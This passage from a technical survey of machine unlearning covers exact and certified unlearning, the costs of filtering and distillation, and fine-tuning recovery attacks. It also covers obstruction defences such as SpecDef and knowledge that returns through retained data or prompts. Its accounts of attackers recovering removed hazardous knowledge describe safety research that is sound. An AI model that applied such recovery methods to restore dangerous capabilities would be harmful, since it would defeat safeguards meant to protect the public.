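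A fairer test would also fine-tune the unfiltered model on PubMed and compare the two curves, so that both models can learn the style. Its main measure would be questions about medical facts. The probability of the correct answer alone isn't an ideal score, since fine-tuning on papers can make any short answer less likely. Comparing that probability with those of wrong answers would help, although models this small may answer little better than chance.

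### Costs and late requests

The methods differ most in when the developer has to know what to remove.

| Method | Extra cost | Can start after pretraining? |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation into random weights | About as many steps as pretraining | Yes |
| UNDO, strongest settings | 60–80% of the compute for retraining | Yes |
| Document filtering | Under 1% of training compute in Deep Ignorance | No |
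| Token filtering | A small fraction of training compute, for the classifier | No |
| Selective gradient masking | About 5–6% more compute for the same general ability | Only for a topic reserved in advance |
| DETER | About 2% more compute and 33–50% more memory, plus the filter | No |

The pretraining methods cost little for a topic that a developer can name in advance, such as biological weapons. If the developer thinks of the topic only after training, using any of these methods requires paying to repeat all of pretraining.

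Gradient masking can also produce two models from one training run, one with the topic for trusted users and one without it. With the settings that removed biology best, the model for trusted users was only about as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. Shilov and colleagues reduced that figure to 30% with looser settings, and deleting the reserved weights still removed most of the knowledge.

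People usually ask a company to delete their personal data after the model is finished, and no developer can reserve weights for everyone who might ask. Of these methods, only distillation can handle such a request without a new pretraining run. The company would first train the model to unlearn the person's details and then distil the result, preferably with the original pretraining text. Doing this for each request would be far too expensive, but many companies already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and they could collect requests and unlearn all the data just before that step. The large model would still hold the data until the company deleted or replaced it.

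It is also uncertain whether distillation can remove something as small as one person's details. Lee and colleagues removed only a language, two arithmetic operations and WMDP's hazardous topics. The deleted documents may also have slightly influenced the teacher's predictions on everything else, which the student copies. That hardly matters for preventing misuse, but it could matter if the law requires the company to remove the influence of the documents themselves.

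## Whether exact and certified unlearning imply resistance

Some unlearning methods are proven to produce the same model as retraining without the forget set, or nearly the same. Such a proof also limits what any recovery test can bring back, including tests not yet invented. But it guarantees only as much resistance as a retrained model would have, and the proofs that give useful bounds cover models far smaller than today's language models.

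### The two definitions

Training involves random choices, so retraining on the same data can give many different models. *Exact unlearning* produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining on the retain set would. One way to do this is to split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each part and combine their outputs. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) note in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* that this makes deletion efficient but reduces utility somewhat.

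*Certified unlearning* allows a small difference. Chuan Guo and colleagues introduced it in 2020, borrowing from differential privacy, a way of limiting how much any one record can affect a result. For every set $S$ of possible weights, the definition requires

$$\Pr[M_{\text{unlearned}}\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M_{\text{reference}}\in S]+\delta$$

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. The number $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ leaves room for rare exceptions. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the probabilities can differ by about 10%, with $\varepsilon=1$ by a factor of 2.7, and with $\varepsilon=3$ by a factor of 20. When both numbers are zero, the unlearning is exact.

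In 2021, Ayush Sekhari and colleagues changed the reference to a model trained on the retain set and then put through the same unlearning procedure with nothing to forget. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) explain why this is convenient in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*. If training involves no randomness, retraining gives one fixed set of weights, and an unlearned model could hardly match it in distribution without reproducing those weights exactly. Running both models through the same random procedure avoids this problem.

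### What a certificate implies for a recovery test

With its data, settings and random seed fixed, a recovery test succeeds on some sets of weights and fails on the rest. Let $S$ be the weights on which it succeeds, and let $p$ be the probability that it succeeds on the reference. The definition then gives

$$\Pr[\text{test succeeds on the unlearned model}]\le e^{\varepsilon}p+\delta$$

If the test uses a random seed, the inequality holds for each seed and therefore for the average. No later change to the weights can weaken the guarantee, a property that differential privacy researchers call *post-processing*. The guarantee covers fine-tuning, rounding and pruning with any amount of compute, even by a tester who has the forget set. However, fine-tuning on that set will also teach the reference model, which makes $p$ high and the bound weak.

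Suppose the test succeeds on 5% of retrained models and $\delta$ is negligible. With $\varepsilon=1$, it can succeed on at most $2.72\times0.05=14\%$ of unlearned models. With $\varepsilon=3$, the same calculation gives $20.1\times0.05=1.004$, which is no limit at all. (Applying the swapped inequality to the test's failures still gives a limit of 95%, but that is hardly more useful.)

The same certificate gives a more useful bound when the tester sets the threshold for success at a score that retrained models almost never reach. Suppose the test has 157 four-option questions and a retrained model can only guess. Fewer than one retrained model in 10,000 would score above 40%, so even with $\varepsilon=3$, at most about 0.2% of unlearned models could do so.

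### No more resistance than the reference has

Yoon and colleagues describe the ideal case, in which fine-tuning a retrained model on harmless data doesn't recover the forgotten text. In that case, $p$ is close to zero, and an exactly unlearned model resists the same attack. An exactly unlearned version of Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifier would stay near 50% on the forgotten aeroplanes, as their retrained one did.

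But some reference models learn the removed material quickly. Dehghani and colleagues' image classifiers needed five pictures to learn a class they had never seen. Exactly unlearned classifiers would recognize the class just as well after the same attack, and the certificate would still be valid.

The retained data may also explicitly contain a forgotten fact, as with the WHO's founding date, so a certificate doesn't imply that the weights carry no information about that fact. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) distinguish removing particular training examples, which is their aim in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, from removing a topic such as Harry Potter from a language model.

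For a certificate to cover a whole topic, such as virology, the developer would have to put every document that teaches it into the forget set. The unlearned model would then be as resistant to recovery as a model trained on filtered data. That is much more resistance than most unlearning methods achieve, but fine-tuning can still teach such a model the topic.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Any copy or paraphrase that the developer fails to list stays in the retain set, and the reference model is trained on it. The certificate remains true, but the model may still repeat the text that someone asked to have deleted.

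The guarantee also covers only what someone can do with the new weights. An attacker who kept the old weights can still use them. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) also cites attacks that compare the models before and after a deletion and recover information about the deleted or retained data. This is a serious gap for models with public weights, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

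An exact unlearning guarantee can also fail when people choose their deletion requests after seeing the model. Suppose a developer tosses a coin for each record and trains only on those that come up heads. To delete a record, the developer drops it and, if the model had used it, retrains on the remaining records that came up heads. This is exact unlearning for any request fixed in advance. But if someone works out from the model which records it used and asks the developer to delete all the others, the final model will have trained on every remaining record. A model retrained with new coin tosses would have used only about half of them.

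Koloskova and colleagues' definition allows a series of deletions only if earlier results don't influence later requests, and Benarroch and colleagues' certificates don't directly cover a series. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) extends the definition to a model that keeps learning new tasks while requests arrive, but it also treats the sequence of requests as given.

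Many proofs also depend on assumptions about the loss, for example that it is convex (shaped like a bowl) or that its curvature changes slowly. In *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) need two constants that limit how fast the loss's gradient and curvature can change. Nobody has a practical way to compute these for a real network, so they set both to 1. They say that this leaves the theory sound but can make the stated $\varepsilon$ imprecise. If the true constants are larger, the true guarantee is weaker than the stated one, and a user of the certificate cannot tell by how much.

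Finally, the proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Rounding the finished weights to four bits does not weaken the guarantee, because it is post-processing, but rounding errors during the unlearning computation can break it. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that these errors can build up over a series of deletions. The stored equations drift, so a model can solve them perfectly and still be too far from the retrained model. The paper's method checks the actual weights just before release. In the experiments, it stopped the bad releases that a check of the stored equations had let through.

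### A reference that may be useless

Koloskova and colleagues use a definition that covers both Guo's and Sekhari's. It requires only that there is some *certifying algorithm* that never sees the forget set and whose output is hard to tell apart from the unlearned model. This algorithm doesn't have to be ordinary retraining, and the developer doesn't have to run it.

A procedure that destroys the model can meet this definition. Suppose unlearning sets every weight to zero. The certifying algorithm can do the same without looking at any data, so the two outputs are identical and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are zero. Adding enough noise to swamp the weights has almost the same effect. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) says the definition "certifies indistinguishability, but not high utility". A certificate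 therefore needs to be reported together with the model's utility.

The choice of reference also changes what $p$ means. Under Sekhari's definition, $p$ is the test's success rate on a retrained model that has also gone through the unlearning procedure. That procedure may damage the model in ways that make relearning slower or faster, so an ordinary retrained model could give quite different results. To check the bound, a tester should apply the procedure to the retrained model before running the recovery test.

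### The noise and the damage it does

Getting close to the retrained weights isn't enough for a certificate, because even a tiny difference could encode the forgotten data, for instance in the last digits of the weights. Most certified methods therefore estimate the retrained weights and then add random noise to hide the remaining error.

The methods of Guo and Sekhari make the estimate in one step, using the slope and curvature of the loss at the original weights. Guo's team adds noise to the training objective, and Sekhari's adds it to the final weights. If the estimate is never more than $\Delta$ away from the reference, it is enough to add Gaussian noise to every weight with standard deviation

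$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

for $\varepsilon$ up to 1. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, this is about $4.8\,\Delta$ per weight. Since the noise falls on all $d$ weights, its total length is about $4.8\,\Delta\sqrt d$. That is roughly 300 times $\Delta$ for a network with 4,000 weights and 400,000 times $\Delta$ for a model with seven billion.

Koloskova and colleagues spread the noise over many steps in a method called *noisy fine-tuning*. It first shrinks the weight vector to a maximum length $C_0$, then repeats the update

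$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\gamma\big(\operatorname{clip}(g_t)+\lambda\theta_t\big)+\xi_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient on retained data, clipped to a maximum length, $\gamma$ is the learning rate, and $\xi_t$ is fresh noise. The term $\lambda\theta_t$ pulls the weights towards zero. If the developer ran this procedure once from the original model and once from a retrained one, the pull towards zero would bring the two runs together, clipping would stop the gradients from driving them far apart, and the noise would hide the remaining difference. Once the guarantee holds, the developer can fine-tune on retained data without noise, because that is post-processing too.

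The proof needs no assumptions about the loss, but the method can severely reduce the model's accuracy. In one run on CIFAR-10 with a network of about 20,000 weights, 30 noisy steps cut accuracy to almost nothing. Ordinary fine-tuning then restored it, and within about one pass over the data the network was ahead of one retrained from scratch. Dolgova and Stich found that the same method cut the accuracy of a larger network, a small vision transformer, from 88% to below 20%, and that 300 steps of further fine-tuning didn't repair it.

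### Why such a proof cannot beat retraining

Dolgova and Stich also found a more basic problem. The proof for noisy fine-tuning never uses the fact that the starting weights came from training. It applies to any two starting points, so one of them can be a set of random weights, $\theta_{\text{random}}$. Call a run a failure if the final model falls short of some target accuracy. Then

$$\Pr[U(\theta_{\text{random}})\text{ fails}]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U(\theta_{\text{original}})\text{ fails}]+2\delta$$

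If the procedure fails 1% of the time when it starts from the original model, then with $\varepsilon=1$ and a negligible $\delta$ it fails at most 2.7% of the time when it starts from random weights. Anyone could therefore start from random weights and reach the same accuracy in the same number of steps. That is a way of retraining, so the certified method can't be much faster than the best way to retrain.

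The argument applies to any method whose proof ignores how the original model was trained and whose number of steps doesn't depend on the weights. It also assumes that retraining with a 2.7% failure rate takes about as long as retraining with a 1% rate. Dolgova and Stich say this could be false for some models, so they present the result as a tension rather than a strict impossibility.

The argument also casts doubt on an explanation that Koloskova and colleagues give for their results. Their small CIFAR-10 network reached 50% accuracy in 23 or 24 passes over the data, while retraining took 30, and they suggest that the noisy steps had left useful information from the original model in the weights. The noisy steps may instead produce a better starting point than the usual random weights. Running the whole procedure from random weights would show which explanation is right. If the certificate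 is right, it should give nearly the same speed-up.

Dolgova and Stich replace the worst-case bound $C_0$ with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models, which allows much less noise. They add the noise to one block of weights at a time. On CIFAR-10 with one class removed, test accuracy was 83.4%, against 86.1% for retraining, and unlearning took 0.85 minutes instead of 46.

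However, the certificate is only as reliable as that estimate, which comes from ten pairs of training runs. Even if all ten distances fall below some value, the chance that the next one exceeds it could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. This chance has to be added to $\delta$, which is $10^{-5}$ in the experiments.

### How far certificates reach in 2026

The table summarises what several teams have certified and what it cost.

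| Work | What the certificate covers | Strength | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koloskova and colleagues | Networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights | $\varepsilon=1$, $\delta=10^{-5}$ | Accuracy collapses, then returns with fine-tuning |
| Koloskova and colleagues | A three-layer network on top of a frozen ResNet-18 | $\varepsilon=1$, $\delta=10^{-5}$ | 85% on CIFAR-10, about 10% sooner than retraining |
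| Zhang and colleagues | Three image classifiers, up to a ResNet-18 | $\varepsilon$ from 100 to 5,000 | Test score falls by less than 0.4 points |
| Dolgova and Stich | Image classifiers, including one with 4.36 million weights and a ResNet-18 | Depends on an estimated distance | 2.8 points below retraining in the example above |
| Zhao and colleagues | A linear layer on top of a frozen model with 3 billion weights | A limit on the distance from the retrained layer | Extra computation for each deletion and check |

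The model in the last row is by far the largest, but the certificate covers only its top layer. Freezing the rest of a model is legitimate if that part was never trained on the forget set. Koloskova and colleagues could certify their whole ResNet-18 because its frozen part had been trained only on public images from another dataset. But the frozen part of a language model contains the facts it learned in pretraining, and certifying a new top layer would not remove them.

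Other recent work reduces the noise. Benarroch and colleagues adjust the noise to the record being deleted, and found that the amount needed varied about tenfold between records. Heinzler and colleagues adjust it to the retained data instead. Both papers study fairly simple problems, such as linear regression on features from a frozen image model, where researchers can calculate how much one record matters. None of these results comes close to certifying all the weights of a large language model.

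*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) describes a method that leaves the weights unchanged, so it removes nothing from the model. It stores extra information during training, then uses it to predict what the model would have done without a given set of examples. This might help testers who don't have a retrained reference, because the method can predict the result of almost any calculation on the weights. In principle, that could include the reference's score after a short recovery test. Gunn has tried the key assumption only on microgpt, a tiny language model, and the method can't help with models that have already finished training.

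### Relearning after certified unlearning

Direct relearning tests of certified methods are rare. Zhang and colleagues ran one on three image classifiers that had unlearned 1,000 randomly chosen pictures. They fine-tuned each model on those pictures and counted the passes needed for the loss to fall to a fixed level.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 25 | 17 | 7 |
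| Certified unlearning | 24 | 25 | 9 |
| Gradient ascent | 21 | 17 | 9 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 17 | 14 | 7 |

The certified models took about as long as the references or longer, but the certificate can't explain this result. With $\varepsilon=100$, the factor $e^\varepsilon$ is about $3\times10^{43}$, so the bound allows a recovery test to succeed every time. The values of $\delta$ ran from 0.1 to 1, and any model meets the definition when $\delta$ is 1.

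A useful certificate would have needed far more noise. The smallest error bound that Zhang and colleagues report for the CIFAR-10 network is 43.8. For $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the formula above then gives noise of about 212 on every weight. They added noise of 0.001, and the network's entire weight vector had a maximum length of 20.

The test was also not very sensitive. Most methods reached the original model's loss on the forgotten pictures within one pass, so Zhang and colleagues chose a lower target to make the differences visible. Gradient ascent, which has no certificate, took as long as the reference to reach the target on CIFAR-10 and longer on SVHN. The fine-tuning data were the forgotten pictures themselves, so the test mixes new learning with recovery. A better test would use the small networks that Koloskova and colleagues certified at $\varepsilon=1$, fine-tune them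 on some of the forgotten examples and measure accuracy on the others.

Adding noise doesn't by itself make an unlearning method certified. The method that Tran and Woo tested by relearning also uses noise, and they prove that it converges exponentially fast. That proof shows how quickly the method settles, but not how close its result is to a retrained model.

### Passing recovery tests does not produce a certificate

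A failed recovery test can refute a certificate. If a test succeeds on a fraction $q$ of unlearned models and a fraction $p$ of references, the definition requires

$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{q-\delta}{p}$$

If $q=0.95$, $p=0.05$ and $\delta$ is negligible, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 2.9, so a claim of $\varepsilon=1$ would be false. Both $q$ and $p$ are rates over many runs of training and unlearning, so a test on a single model can't measure them.

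Sarmasarkar and colleagues built an audit on this principle, using guesses about the training data instead of relearning. They divide some of the data into batches, randomly choose half, and train a model on the chosen batches and the retained data. They then unlearn the chosen batches. From the unlearned weights, the auditor guesses which batches the model was trained on. After repeating this many times, the auditor converts the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. Guessing many batches at once can give very high bounds, because so many correct guesses would be extremely unlikely by chance.

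On CIFAR-100 and Shakespeare's text, methods without certificates, including gradient ascent and fine-tuning on retained data, often had lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ above 50. Noisy fine-tuning and another certified method had very small lower bounds. But a small lower bound doesn't put any upper limit on $\varepsilon$, and a better audit might produce a larger bound.

Some researchers accept a narrower guarantee. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes certification that compares the unlearned and retrained models only through chosen *readout functions*, which turn a model's behaviour into a number that an attacker might use. This is more practical for complex models, but it covers relearning only if one of the chosen functions measures the score after fine-tuning.

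Running more recovery tests can't provide the guarantee of a certificate either. To show with 95% confidence that one particular attack succeeds on fewer than one unlearned model in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 separate runs of training and unlearning, with the attack failing every time. A certificate has to cover every possible attack and every forget set.

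## Passing without removal and failing after it

A developer can make a model resist fine-tuning without removing any knowledge from it. Conversely, a model trained without the forget set may learn the missing knowledge from a few examples, or use it when a prompt supplies it. Evaluators therefore need separate evidence that a model resists fine-tuning and that the knowledge has been removed.

### Weights that break under training

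Rosati and colleagues' SpecDef method leaves all of a model's knowledge in place. It changes some of the weights so that the model answers as before but stops working when someone applies ordinary fine-tuning.

For example, a layer with a single weight might multiply its input by 2. Replacing it with two layers, one that multiplies by $a=20{,}000$ and one that multiplies by $b=0.0001$, leaves the output unchanged. But if a fine-tuning step adds 0.00001 to $b$, the product rises from 2 to 2.2, whereas the same step would have moved the original weight only to 2.00001.

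Put in terms of curvature, the loss now bends much more sharply. If the input is 1 and the loss is the squared distance from a target $y$, then

$$L=(ab-y)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial b^2}=2a^2$$

Gradient descent on such a loss is stable only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the curvature. The curvature is 2 for the original weight and $8\times10^8$ for $b$, so the limit falls from 1 to $2.5\times10^{-9}$. Above the limit, each step overshoots by more than the last. Learning rates far below the usual ones make the steps too small to teach the model anything in a reasonable time. Rosati and colleagues found that even models without SpecDef didn't reach their target within 510 steps at rates below $10^{-6}$.

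In a real model, SpecDef does this to whole matrices. It splits a weight matrix into its singular value decomposition, multiplies the 25 largest singular values by a factor $\alpha$, and adds a second matrix that compensates:

$$W=U\Sigma V^\top=\big(U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top\big)\big(U\tilde\Sigma V^\top\big)$$

Here $\tilde\Sigma$ contains the enlarged values. The main experiments changed five randomly chosen layers. Even with $\alpha$ set to one billion, no benchmark score moved by more than one point, and perplexity changed by 0.02.

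Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a Llama model unlearned with erasure of language memory, and also to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with no unlearning. Before fine-tuning, the unlearned model answered about 20% of the held-out WMDP biology questions correctly, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 51%. They then fine-tuned both models on the other biology questions. Each cell below gives the average number of steps before a run ended and the final accuracy. The SpecDef columns use $\alpha=10{,}000$.

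| Learning rate | Unlearned | Unlearned, with SpecDef | Never unlearned | Never unlearned, with SpecDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 120 (61.6%) | 13 (20.4%) | 93 (60.7%) | 16 (24.4%) |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 33 (64.4%) | 10 (22.4%) | 26 (61.7%) | 10 (21.6%) |
| $10^{-5}$ | 26 (65.8%) | 10 (21.7%) | 20 (65.9%) | 10 (21.4%) |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 33 (65.1%) | 10 (19.0%) | 16 (63.3%) | 10 (17.5%) |

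Every run with SpecDef ended because the model's perplexity had doubled. Someone who looked only at final accuracy would conclude that neither model knew any biology, although one had answered half the questions a few steps earlier.

Rosati and colleagues count these runs as successes for the defence, because an attacker has no use for a ruined model. That is reasonable when judging a defence, but in a test of removal the runs are only failed attacks and don't show that the knowledge is gone. Rounding the weights doesn't settle the question, because it also ruined the models immediately.

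The outcome can also depend on the optimiser. With $\alpha=1{,}000$, AdamW broke the unlearned model in every run at all but the lowest learning rate. Muon passed 60% in about 140 steps, compared with 316 without SpecDef, and failed only at larger values of $\alpha$. Rosati and colleagues also prove, under standard assumptions about the network, that an attacker who knows enough can undo any obstruction of this kind with computation that grows linearly with the size of the model.

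SpecDef blocks training on any data, so a tester can fine-tune the same model on a few invented facts as a control, using the same settings as the attack. A model that has lost its knowledge of biology should still learn that an invented author was born in 1936. If the model breaks instead, the attack's failure doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed.

### Resisting more than a model that never learned

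The SpecDef models also resisted fine-tuning better than the model trained on filtered data, which did eventually pass 60%. Removal can at most leave a model with no information about a fact, and such a model should learn the fact at the normal rate. Any extra resistance must therefore come from something other than lost knowledge, such as an obstacle to training or a learned avoidance of the topic.

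DETER, the method by Glarou and Jaggi, is a less extreme case. Their suppressed model needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning as a merely filtered one to reach the same loss, although neither contained much knowledge that could be hidden. But a similar obstacle to fine-tuning could hide extensive knowledge in another model. To see how broad the obstacle is, a tester could fine-tune the model on invented facts about medicine and, separately, about an unrelated subject. If only the medical facts are slow to learn, the obstacle is specific to the topic, and a control that used only unrelated facts would have missed it.

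The extra resistance is useful if the aim is to prevent misuse. But Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for matching a model retrained without the forget set. By that standard, suppressing an ability that the retrained model would have is also an error.

### Knowledge implied by the retained data

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy model that learns concepts built from simpler ones: a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still uses "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras, so one sentence is enough to define a tiger again. Removing those two concepts as well would damage the model's knowledge of zebras.

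Fine-tuning can fill such a gap just as a definition can. In a real case, Dehghani and colleagues' image classifiers quickly learned a class that was missing from their original training. They therefore failed a demanding relearning test, even though they had no knowledge of the class to remove.

Sometimes the model doesn't need the examples. CommonCanvas, an image generator that Bogen and colleagues discuss, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. These included no unlicensed copies of copyrighted Mickey Mouse pictures, but some were personal photographs in which he appears, such as ones taken at Disney World. The model draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse when given his name as the prompt.

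Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that people mix up two goals here. *Untraining* removes the influence of the particular examples in the forget set. What they call *unlearning* removes the whole concept that those examples represent, so its reference is a model trained without any example of the concept. To see how much difference one example makes, they use a memorisation score introduced by Vitaly Feldman in 2020:

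$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr[\text{correct on } i\mid i \text{ in training}]-\Pr[\text{correct on } i\mid i \text{ left out}]$$

The score is near zero if a model would get the example right without training on it. If every example in the forget set has such a score, they write, the right way to untrain the model is to leave it unchanged. But if a thousand documents give the WHO's founding year, each has a score near zero because a model can still learn the year from the other 999. Leaving out all thousand could remove that knowledge. The tester therefore needs the score for the forget set as a whole, which a retrained reference provides.

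In a recovery test, the goal of the removal determines whether the reference model's training data should leave out only the listed documents or everything on the topic. Triantafillou and colleagues add that some abilities have no such reference model. For example, a model can learn to detect edges from almost any picture, so there is no natural set of pictures to leave out.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

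Shumailov and colleagues call the return of removed knowledge through a prompt "ununlearning", and argue that it makes even exact unlearning inadequate for controlling what a model does. They conclude that developers will also need to filter prompts and answers. They ran no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues saw the effect when they gave their filtered models the relevant abstracts.

A correct answer here doesn't refute a claim of removal, because the prompt contains the information. Under the data-processing argument, a model can answer correctly after removal whenever the tester's own data contain the information. A tester should record such a result as a measure of what the model can do with outside help.

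Anyone who can paste a dangerous paper into a prompt already has the paper, but Bogen and colleagues point out that a model could still explain the parts the reader doesn't understand. A search tool could also find the paper for someone who doesn't have it.

Prompts can also expose private information that the developer has removed. In another of Bogen and colleagues' examples, a developer retrains a model without one person's records. A user then enters that person's address and other public details, and the model still infers the person's health status from what it learned about similar people.

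Bogen and colleagues conclude from cases like these that suppressing outputs is no substitute for removing data, and that removing data doesn't guarantee the outputs will change. They suspect that suppression is often what people really want, and doubt that unlearning will ever fully satisfy legal requirements.

In *Position*, Yoon and colleagues accept the gap but don't see it as a fault of removal. They argue that if the permitted data contain an answer, a correctly unlearned model should be able to give it. A developer who still wants the model to withhold that answer has a different goal, which should have a different name. They also explain why refusing to answer may not be enough. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to remove the effect. The model could refuse every question in that dataset and still be better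 at mathematics because it was trained on them. Testing for this requires new problems and a comparison with the reference.

### Telling the four cases apart

In the table, "resists" means that the score on the forgotten material stays low after a stated fine-tuning attack.

| Removed? | Resists? | Example | What identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A model that never learned a list of random birthdays, fine-tuned on some and tested on the others | It learns new invented facts normally but does no better than the control on the held-out birthdays |
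| Yes | No | An image classifier that never saw a class but recognises it after five pictures | A retrained reference relearns just as fast |
| No | Yes | A model unlearned with erasure of language memory and then given SpecDef | It can't learn new invented facts with the same settings |
| No | No | A model unlearned with RMU | Held-out facts return although the fine-tuning data don't contain them |

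The hardest cases to tell apart are removal and obstruction, because both can prevent attacks from recovering the knowledge. If the model can still learn new facts, that normally rules out a general obstruction like SpecDef, but it doesn't prove removal. A model in which each fact was hidden separately could also pass that control, although Deeb and Roger tried to build one and failed. Disclosure by the developer of how the model was made may settle more than another attack would. For instance, unusually large singular values would be a reason to suspect obstruction.

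When the attack recovers knowledge, the tester needs a reference or a set of independent facts to tell whether the model had kept it.

### Which uses need removal

Removal is necessary when the objection is to the training data itself. Bogen and colleagues expect that suppressing outputs would probably not satisfy a law that requires a company to remove someone's data from a model, though lawyers still debate whether the GDPR's right to erasure covers trained models. Removal is also necessary when a company has used another's mathematical reasoning without permission. In these cases, the deleted data doesn't have to be harder to relearn than it would be for a model retrained without it. If someone later teaches the model the same details again, the original deletion is still valid.

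When a model with public weights has dangerous knowledge, its developer needs to make that knowledge hard to recover, and removal matters as a way to do this. Rosati and colleagues distinguish accidents from attacks. SpecDef could stop a company from accidentally undoing a safeguard, but it would also stop the company from fine-tuning the model for its own purposes, which is a common reason to download one. Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit that makes obstruction a poor defense against a skilled attacker. Removal at least forces the attacker to find the information and teach it to the model.

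A service that only has to keep certain outputs from its users may need neither. Bogen and colleagues compare this to a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results in Europe without necessarily deleting the underlying data. An output filter can do something similar for a model. It may even need the knowledge, since a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise him. *SoK* calls suppression the more pragmatic aim because complete removal is hard to guarantee. But a filter outside the model protects only the company's own service, and anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without it.
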